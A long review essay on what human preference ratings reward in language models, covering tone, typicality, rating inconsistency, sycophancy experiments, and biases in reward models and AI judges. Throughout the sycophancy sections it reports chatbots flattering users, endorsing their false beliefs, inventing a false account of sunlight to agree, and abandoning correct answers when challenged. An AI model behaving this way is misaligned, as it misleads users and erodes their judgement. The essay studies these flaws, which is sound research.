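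Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar result on the same dataset with different measures. They used Perspective, a Google tool for classifying online comments, to estimate the probability that an answer was compassionate, told a personal story, gave reasons and so on. A combined measure of reasoning and nuance was the strongest predictor of getting the top score in a conversation. Its coefficient of 1.036 means that raising the measure by ten percentage points raises the odds of the top score by about 11 per cent. (The paper gives 18 per cent because it divides the effect of a full hundred-point rise by ten.) The same increase in compassion went with a score about 2 per cent higher, while the same increase in personal storytelling went with a score about 6 per cent lower.

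Two of their other findings depend on whether one looks at top scores or all scores. Answers with more signs of toxicity were more likely to get the top score, especially in controversial conversations, but they tended to get lower scores overall. Curiosity, meaning that the answer asked questions back, showed the same reversal. Unlike Chen's analysis, the analysis of scores doesn't fully remove differences between conversations, so the two results may differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. Even so, a model trained only on the top-scoring answers could learn something that it wouldn't learn from the full scores.

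Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone more directly. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how much more probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". "Hello!" scores high and a string of computer code scores low. The scores broadly matched four annotators' judgements of which texts sounded human. HumT correlates 0.87 with a similar score for social closeness and 0.45 with one for warmth.

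Across five collections of preferences, including PRISM and votes from Arena, the preferred answers were on average less warm and less human-like in tone. In the Arena votes, this held within every topic, even life advice and creative writing. The only exception was greetings in PRISM, where people slightly preferred the friendlier answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest difference, in PRISM, was about 4 per cent in how likely an answer was to seem human. The paper's text gives the preferred answers the higher average, which contradicts its conclusion, so the two averages were probably swapped. The five collections also differ in kind, since UltraFeedback records the preferences of an AI judge and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset doesn't consist of prompts to a language model.

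A bigger weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared averages for the same prompt without controlling for anything else. In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot how old it is. The rejected answer is "i am 30 years old" and the preferred one explains that it is an AI. In another, the rejected answer opens with a greeting and a long disclaimer before getting to the configuration file the user wanted. Human-like answers may have lost because they came from weaker models, or because they were false or slow to get to the point. Chen's regression, which holds length, refusals and the identity of the model fixed, gives positive sentiment and praise weights that are near zero rather than negative.

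Cheng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs from PRISM, Arena and UltraFeedback in which raters had preferred the less human-like answer, then asked new annotators to compare its answers with those of the original model. The annotators chose the less human-like model's answer for 40 per cent of prompts and the original's for 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while another objected to an AI implying that it was sorry.

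A friendly tone, then, seems to do little on average to make people prefer a chatbot's answer when they want information. This is consistent with the poetry contests, where people tended to prefer the more pleasant poems, because pleasantness there meant how much they enjoyed the text. A clear, well-organised answer about moths can be enjoyable without being friendly. People who are indifferent to friendly phrases may also still prefer answers that agree with them.

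### An estimate of the taste for familiar text

None of these features captures novelty very well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried to measure the taste for its opposite, typicality. They assumed that the score behind a rating has two main parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{usefulness} + \alpha \times \text{typicality}$$

Typicality here is the answer's log-probability according to a base model, and α is the weight that raters give it. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers. (The full equation has a noise term as well, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared.)

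To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and treated the answers in each pair as equally useful. If the hypothesis is right, the more typical answer should tend to get the higher helpfulness score. They measured typicality as the average log-probability that a base model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment). The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each plus or minus 0.07. They also ran checks on other preference datasets.

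Suppose each token of one answer is on average 1.65 times as probable as each token of the other, a difference of 0.5 in log-probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 gives the more typical answer a 57 per cent chance of being preferred. That is a modest advantage in one comparison, though Zhang and colleagues argue that training can turn it into mode collapse. This α can't go straight into their equation for mode collapse, because the equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer and α was estimated using the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total.

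The very small p-values (below 10⁻¹⁴) rule out chance, but the result could still come from other differences in quality between equally correct answers. One may be clear and complete while another is muddled, repetitive or off topic. A base model assigns low probability to muddled text. It also assigns low probability to irrelevant answers, because it calculates the probability of an answer given the prompt. Helpfulness scores would then rise with typicality even if annotators had no preference for familiar text.

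Even a modest link between typicality and clarity could change the conclusion. Suppose helpfulness depends on both, with a weight of 1 on clarity, and answers one unit more typical are on average 0.4 units clearer. A regression that leaves out clarity would then overestimate α by 0.4, so only 0.17 of the published 0.57 would reflect a taste for familiar text. The weight and the 0.4 are invented, but matching answers on correctness doesn't rule them out. Length could have a similar effect. Later words are often easier to predict than early ones, so long answers tend to have a higher average probability, and raters often favour long answers regardless of typicality.

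Even the matching on correctness is imprecise because the annotators used a coarse scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added direct comparisons to a later dataset in the same series, annotators could still prefer one answer over another when both had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Two answers with the same correctness score may likewise differ in how correct they are.

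HelpSteer also has scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so researchers could control for more of these differences. If α stayed near 0.57 after that, the case that raters like typicality itself would be much stronger. For now, the estimate is decent evidence that more typical answers get higher helpfulness scores, but weak evidence of why. It also seems to conflict with the Arena votes that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, where answers with more novel phrases did slightly better, if anything. Both results can be right, though, because an answer can be clear and predictable for most of its length and still contain a striking phrase, and readers may like both qualities.

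### Would the same person give the same score again?

All these analyses assume that a score expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this by looking for PRISM participants who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of the 683 pairs of repeat scores (about 20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

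They also report that the median participant was inconsistent in 56 per cent of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 per cent, unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs or the median excludes people who were never inconsistent. The 20 per cent figure is safer to quote.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers given by people who have no opinion on the question, and another 14 as preferences apparently made up on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The sorting relied heavily on subject matter and counted trivial exchanges as non-attitudes, so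 it isn't independent evidence that people lack opinions mainly about trivial exchanges.

Some of these cases may also have a more ordinary explanation. Participants scored several answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve 100 next to three bad answers but 50 next to a better one. Their order of preference could be stable even as the scores change. Training on comparisons instead of raw scores would avoid this particular problem.

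In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is instead of how good an answer is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 16.7 per cent of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm scores on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the results in one direction. The difference in average scores may partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

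The paper acknowledges that nobody has shown that filtering out unstable ratings makes a better reward model. It uses these two datasets because in the more widely used ones, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, so it is unknown how stable the ratings in most training data are.

Unstable ratings cause different kinds of error depending on what decides them. In the earlier example of the two coffee poems, the aroma poem wins 73 per cent of comparisons and leads by 1 in the Bradley-Terry score. If a fifth of the raters have no preference and choose at random, its share falls to 68 per cent and its lead to 0.77. The aroma poem still ranks first, and more ratings will make the estimate more precise. If that fifth instead always picks the longer poem, the lead becomes 1.29 when the aroma poem is longer and 0.34 when it is shorter, and more ratings won't correct either figure.

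Position on the screen is one cue that might work this way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 per cent, either because they had read it more recently or because stronger models happened to write more of the second answers. Developers can remove an effect of position by shuffling the order, but length and familiarity are part of the answer itself, so raters with no opinion may train a model to give long or conventional answers even when nobody particularly wants them.

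## Experiments on whether people prefer answers that agree with them

In the PRISM conversations, a friendly tone seems to do little to raise an answer's score. Agreeing with the user might do more, but the text features in those analyses barely measured agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested directly for a preference for agreement, and much of the later work builds on it.

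"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first showed that five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tailored their answers to the user. In one test, a user asked Claude 2 to comment on a short argument about why the sun looks white from space. When the user said they really liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and accurate. When the user said they really disliked it, Claude 2 objected to a "flawed premise" and supported this with a false account of sunlight. The assistants also backed down when mildly challenged. After the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42 per cent of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98 per cent.

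All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues went looking for a cause in the ratings.

### Agreement in recorded comparisons

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two answers. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or funnier, and which agreed better with the views the user had stated or implied. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts which answer people prefer from a weighted sum of these differences. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

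Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But the effect was small. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers varied the data or left features out, an authoritative tone sometimes predicted the choice better than agreement did.

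The 23 features included friendliness, politeness and empathy, so the weight on agreement shouldn't simply reflect a taste for friendly answers, provided that GPT-4 could tell these qualities apart. A bigger problem is that the agreement feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian, a rater who prefers an answer suggesting lentil stew to one suggesting roast chicken is rewarding a more useful answer. The analysis doesn't separate this from rewarding an answer that endorses a false belief, so it is better evidence that raters like agreement in a broad sense than that they like sycophancy.

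### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also built a test in which agreement and truth conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to the belief that the seeds are the spiciest part of a chilli, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each. They concede that a few may be true. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment.

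To get convincing sycophantic answers, the experiment used best-of-N sampling, keeping whichever of 4,096 answers a reward model scored highest. Raters therefore judged falsehoods far more persuasive than those a chatbot would normally produce. A person wrote some of the truthful answers as bare corrections, and a model wrote fuller ones explaining why the user was wrong.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Much of the 95 per cent result may therefore be due to the missing explanation rather than to agreement, since raters in other datasets also prefer fuller answers.

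Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answers only with the fuller corrections. Five people judged each pair, without internet access or any other way to check facts. They chose the correction more often than not, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues conclude that collecting more ratings from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

However, these results don't show that agreement itself made the answers more appealing. Suppose being true adds $a$ to an answer's score and agreeing with the user adds $b$. In this test the agreeing answer is always the false one, so its lead is $b - a$. A judge who can't recognise the truth and doesn't care about agreement has $a = b = 0$ and picks the sycophantic answer half the time. The reward model's 45 per cent on the hardest misconceptions is close to that, so near-random choice could explain it.

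Sharma and colleagues tested only users who were wrong, so separating $a$ from $b$ would require a second set of prompts in which the user is right and a persuasive answer wrongly contradicts them. The agreeing answer's lead would then be $a + b$. Suppose it wins 45 per cent of comparisons when the user is wrong, a lead of −0.20 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If it wins 75 per cent when the user is right, its lead there is 1.10, and $b$ is half the sum of the two leads, or 0.45, which indicates a real taste for agreement. If it wins only 55 per cent when the user is right, $b$ is zero.

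### Some forms of sycophancy fell

If a reward model favours agreement, optimising a language model to score well on it might make the language model more sycophantic. To test this, Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy. "Feedback sycophancy" is giving warmer comments on a text when the user likes it. "Answer sycophancy" is shifting a factual answer towards the user's suggestion. "Mimicry sycophancy" is repeating a user's mistake, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

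Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-N sampling, which used Claude 2's reward model to select from up to 32 answers by an earlier model. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a similar run with an older model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Shapira and colleagues' theory of how training amplifies sycophancy therefore has to account for cases in which optimisation reduced it.

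Feedback sycophancy was the only form of sycophancy that increased in both reinforcement-learning runs. One possible reason is that raters penalize a response only slightly for flattering an argument, whereas a response that endorses a wrong answer loses whatever reward they give for truth.

Even where sycophancy fell, a better judge could have reduced it further. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic judge from the same reward model by adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting answers with this judge consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting with the ordinary reward model. The researchers also drew 4,096 answers for each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have had to pick a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, but Claude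 2's reward model picked one about 75 per cent of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, therefore, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one.

Human preferences may only partly explain these results. Claude 2's reward model was trained partly on AI judgements of harmlessness, and the models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training also contributed.

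### Confidence when raters can't check

The crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up had to judge answers about the misconceptions by how convincing they were. To study part of what makes an answer convincing, Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark errors and give overall preference scores.

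The annotators preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. Asking raters about accuracy separately is therefore an unreliable way to correct for confident wording. The overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model more assertive.

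Confident wording makes sycophancy harder to notice. A rater who compares a firm endorsement of a false belief with a hedged correction may choose the endorsement because it sounds more confident. Confident wording doesn't necessarily favour the user's opinion, though, because a chatbot can be just as assertive when it contradicts someone.

### Telling people they were right

In Sharma's misconception test, the raters judged answers to someone else's mistake. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complain in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy neglects how people perceive it. Several recent experiments have begun to address this by having people talk to a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them and then rate it.

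*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest published set of these experiments. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had answered otherwise. Participants read an answer that either approved of or condemned the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants were in the United States.

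The table gives the effect of approval compared with condemnation. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Effect of approval, in points | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
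| Wish to use it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving answers higher on every measure. In the live chats, their 0.46-point advantage in quality was a rise of 9 per cent, so people whose chatbot had disapproved of their conduct still rated its responses about 5 out of 7.

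The first experiment also varied tone, wording each verdict in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect of its own on any outcome. It changed only how much approval raised moral trust, and that effect was barely significant. This fits the PRISM results on friendly phrases. People gave higher ratings to answers that said they were in the right, whether the tone was warm or neutral. In the second experiment, participants trusted the same text more if they believed a person had written it, but the label didn't change how much approval affected their view of the conflict.

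### Approval against neutrality

These experiments don't show whether people like approval or dislike condemnation. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the participant told it. Someone who had behaved well could reasonably give the condemning chatbot a lower rating. That chatbot may also have talked some people out of a correct belief that they were in the right, which would explain part of the gap in how right people felt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that participants often took "neutral" answers as approval.

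In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Both had identical instructions on tone and format, but the sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation and recognition of the person's strengths. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant.

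In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, including a sycophantic one and one that questioned their views, then chose which one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objective advice. The reported test statistic implies that about 25 and 20 per cent chose the other two chatbots, so at least about a fifth of participants preferred the one that challenged them.

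A three-week experiment with 1,364 people suggests that the appeal of sycophancy doesn't wear off quickly. Participants talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot every other day, and the sycophantic chatbot's users consistently found their conversations more helpful. They also felt increasingly understood, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

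The harm to people's judgement looks smaller when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. The study didn't directly replicate Cheng's experiments, which asked how right people felt and whether they would make amends. But it suggests that part of Cheng's effect may have come from the condemning chatbot making people more apologetic.

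### Political opinions and more sycophancy than usual

People also seem to dislike being challenged in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to a summary in Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, sycophantic chatbots made people's beliefs more extreme and more certain than control conditions did. People enjoyed talking to disagreeable chatbots less and wanted to use them less, and these chatbots did not make their beliefs less extreme. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the enjoyment came from validation.

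Participants in Rathje's experiments also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect over three weeks of personal advice and found no significant increase in how people rated themselves against the average person. The studies differed in topics and comparison groups, so the results may not conflict, but the evidence for an effect on self-image is weaker than the evidence for an effect on enjoyment.

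In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested the effects of making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still finished with the right one on 81.9 per cent of questions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version.

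Two hundred people then discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Participants also found it less respectful, despite its instructions. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. After adjustment, satisfaction with the strongly sycophantic version was about 0.12 points lower than with the ordinary one, well within the margin of error.

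With about fifty people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for extra sycophancy. The ordinary version was also fairly agreeable. On one benchmark it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. If approval does level off, ratings would push a disagreeable model towards agreement but give developers little reason to make models more or less agreeable than current ones.

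Agreement did not measurably improve people's work in a second experiment, in which 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. Another language model graded the final emails as about equally good with every version.

Naveed and Fain can't say whether people marked the accuracy-first chatbot down for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, since the instructions changed both. They also cite studies in which the effect of agreement on trust depended on the task and on how the chatbot expressed it. In an international survey they mention, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But people may want the truth and still fail to notice when a chatbot is just agreeing with them. Cheng's participants described the approving and condemning chatbots as "objective" and "fair" about equally often. People could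 recognize sycophancy when *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked them about it directly. They rated the highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others, a very large difference.

### Three reasons to choose the agreeing answer

Raters might favour an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's belief, because support seems kinder, or because they can't check the facts and the answer sounds convincing. The experiments on facts and those on personal conflicts point to different reasons.

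For factual questions, kindness is the least likely of the three explanations. Sharma's crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's beliefs, so the sycophantic answers didn't flatter them, although some may have wanted the chatbot to be gentle with a stranger. It is much harder to tell whether they shared the false beliefs or simply couldn't check the answers. Either explanation would predict that they chose the truth less reliably on harder misconceptions, which they did. The hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 considered most probable, and presumably people believe these most often too. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether the crowdworkers themselves believed the misconceptions, such as the claim that the seeds are the spiciest part of a chilli.

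Kindness is a better-supported explanation in conversations about personal problems, if it means making people feel understood rather than using warm words. Ibrahim and colleagues kept tone constant and found that people still preferred the sycophantic chatbot, citing how well it understood them. The other two explanations remain possible, because people usually believe they were right in their own quarrels, and nobody can look up who was.

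One experiment could separate the three. It would use factual questions with known answers and record each rater's beliefs beforehand. Half the prompts would come from users who are right and half from users who are wrong, to distinguish a preference for agreement from an inability to recognise the truth. It would then vary the conditions as follows.

| Reason for choosing the agreeing answer | Change that should remove the preference |
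|---|---|
| The rater shares the user's belief | Use raters who believe the opposite |
| The rater finds support kinder | Have someone other than the user judge, and write the disagreement just as kindly |
| The rater can't check the facts | Give the rater reliable evidence |

The second row needs both changes. If only the wording became kinder, users might still prefer the answer that agrees with them because being agreed with is itself pleasant, as Ibrahim's results suggest. The raters should therefore include both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers reading the same answers. If the prompt writers still favour false agreement when they can see the evidence, and the strangers don't, then better fact-checking by raters won't remove the bias from users' ratings of their own conversations.

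## Whether reward models and AI judges copy the raters' tastes

Raters' tastes reach a language model only through a reward model or an AI judge, except where developers run DPO on human comparisons. If the reward model or judge gets those tastes wrong, training will favour answers that the raters wouldn't have chosen.

### Five features, changed one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions so that both would have the side effects of rewriting. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version uses the term "adipocyte lipolysis" where the plain one mentions body weight,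 and the sycophantic version calls the user's question insightful.

Each feature had 100 pairs of answers. Three people chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. Most of these raters were recruited through Prolific, but three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, which required knowledge of language-technology research. Four reward models scored the same pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

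On average, the reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in over 60 per cent of pairs. Their scores conflicted with the human majority's choice in 39.4 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. The last column of the table gives the change in that rate after the researchers retrained the models, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals.

| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it | Change in mismatch after retraining |
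|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models matched people's strong preference for lists almost exactly, but they matched people much less closely on length. People rejected the longer version about two times in three, while the reward models usually scored it higher. The extra length here was mostly padding, so the result supports the idea that PRISM participants rated long answers highly for their content.

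On sycophancy, the reward models and people chose the exaggerated version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6 per cent of individual pairs. The annotators may have had little shared taste for the models to copy. Their agreement score was 74.1 per cent, on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, and random choices would average 75 per cent. The agreement score for length was no better, so some of the mismatch between models and people on length is probably noise in the human majority. The sycophantic versions also mixed compliments with agreement, and the annotators were reading replies to other people's opinions, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. Users judging replies to their own opinions might have chosen differently.

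AI judges did clearly favour sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Replacing these annotators with these judges would have added a bias that the annotators didn't have.

### How a reward model learns to like jargon

People chose the version with jargon in only about a fifth of the constructed pairs, but the training data slightly favoured jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. This is likely because jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers. If raters pick the answer that names the right drug, a reward model can learn to reward technical vocabulary even though the raters were rewarding accuracy.

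The correlations fit this explanation. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the constructed pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the change of sign is more important, because it means that people on average mildly disliked the exaggerated features while the reward model liked them.

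Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix this with training pairs that break the association. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further, still marking the original winner as better. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the average mismatch fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

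Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, the only features whose interval excludes zero. The mismatch on sycophancy rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, which could be chance. The paper attributes the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. The added pairs always train the reward model against a feature, so a developer first needs human judgements on matched pairs to find out whether the model overvalues that feature.

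### Tastes inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's biases. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another, trained by the same developer on the same preference data but built on Meta's Llama, scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The reward models also overvalued frequent tokens, which is a crude preference for the familiar.

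Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, then trained reward models built on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together, and both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen, a third model family.

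These experiments show that reward models trained on identical ratings can have different preferences. They concern single words and broad values, so they don't show that a reward model inherits a preference for agreement or cliché from its base model.

### When the taste gets lost

Reward models may also fail to learn something that raters care about. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after screening out texts with obvious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators had scored each text for creativity, reserving the top score for writing with originality and flair. Standard reward models, which output a score directly, agreed with the annotators on 52.7 per cent of pairs, and AI judges on 53.9 per cent.

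The 52.7 per cent figure averages only four reward models. Two of them have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but even without those two, the average would be far from reliable agreement. A reward model this close to guessing gives training almost no signal about originality, so other features, such as lists, would decide most of the scores, and novelty could decline even though the raters valued it.

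Reward models can learn this taste. One that writes out its reasoning before choosing agreed with the annotators on 81.8 per cent of the English pairs. The paper's abstract gives this figure for reasoning reward models in general, but it is the best single result, and the three such models averaged about 65 per cent over both languages. The training data also matter. Saakyan and colleagues tested reward models trained on experts' edits of AI-written text. Professional writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if it came from a passage that these models scored highly (odds ratio 1.30).

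### AI judges and familiar text

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found evidence that AI judges favour familiar text. It compared GPT-4's scores for summaries with those of expert annotators, and GPT-4 favoured predictable summaries more than the experts did. GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores when the source article was predictable, while the experts' scores showed no such pattern. This second result is hard to explain as a preference for better writing, since the summariser didn't write the article.

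A preference for familiar text might also explain why AI judges seem to favour their own answers, which are predictable to them. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the judges favoured predictable answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. But familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge and still found clear self-preference on a coding benchmark, though hardly any on a health benchmark. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead attributes an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference to judges being uncertain about which answer is better.

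*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of human and AI ratings of creative writing. The study used 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An AI judge, Llama 3.3, and 115 people scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. People found the human and AI stories about equally creative, scoring them 3.16 and 3.27. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every AI story 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90.

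Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 hadn't written any of the stories, so a better description is a preference for AI-typical style. The judge tended to give more predictable stories higher scores on every quality, including originality and surprise. People also tended to rate more predictable stories higher, though only weakly. For the human-written stories, the judge's scores for surprise were almost unrelated to people's (a rank correlation of 0.01).

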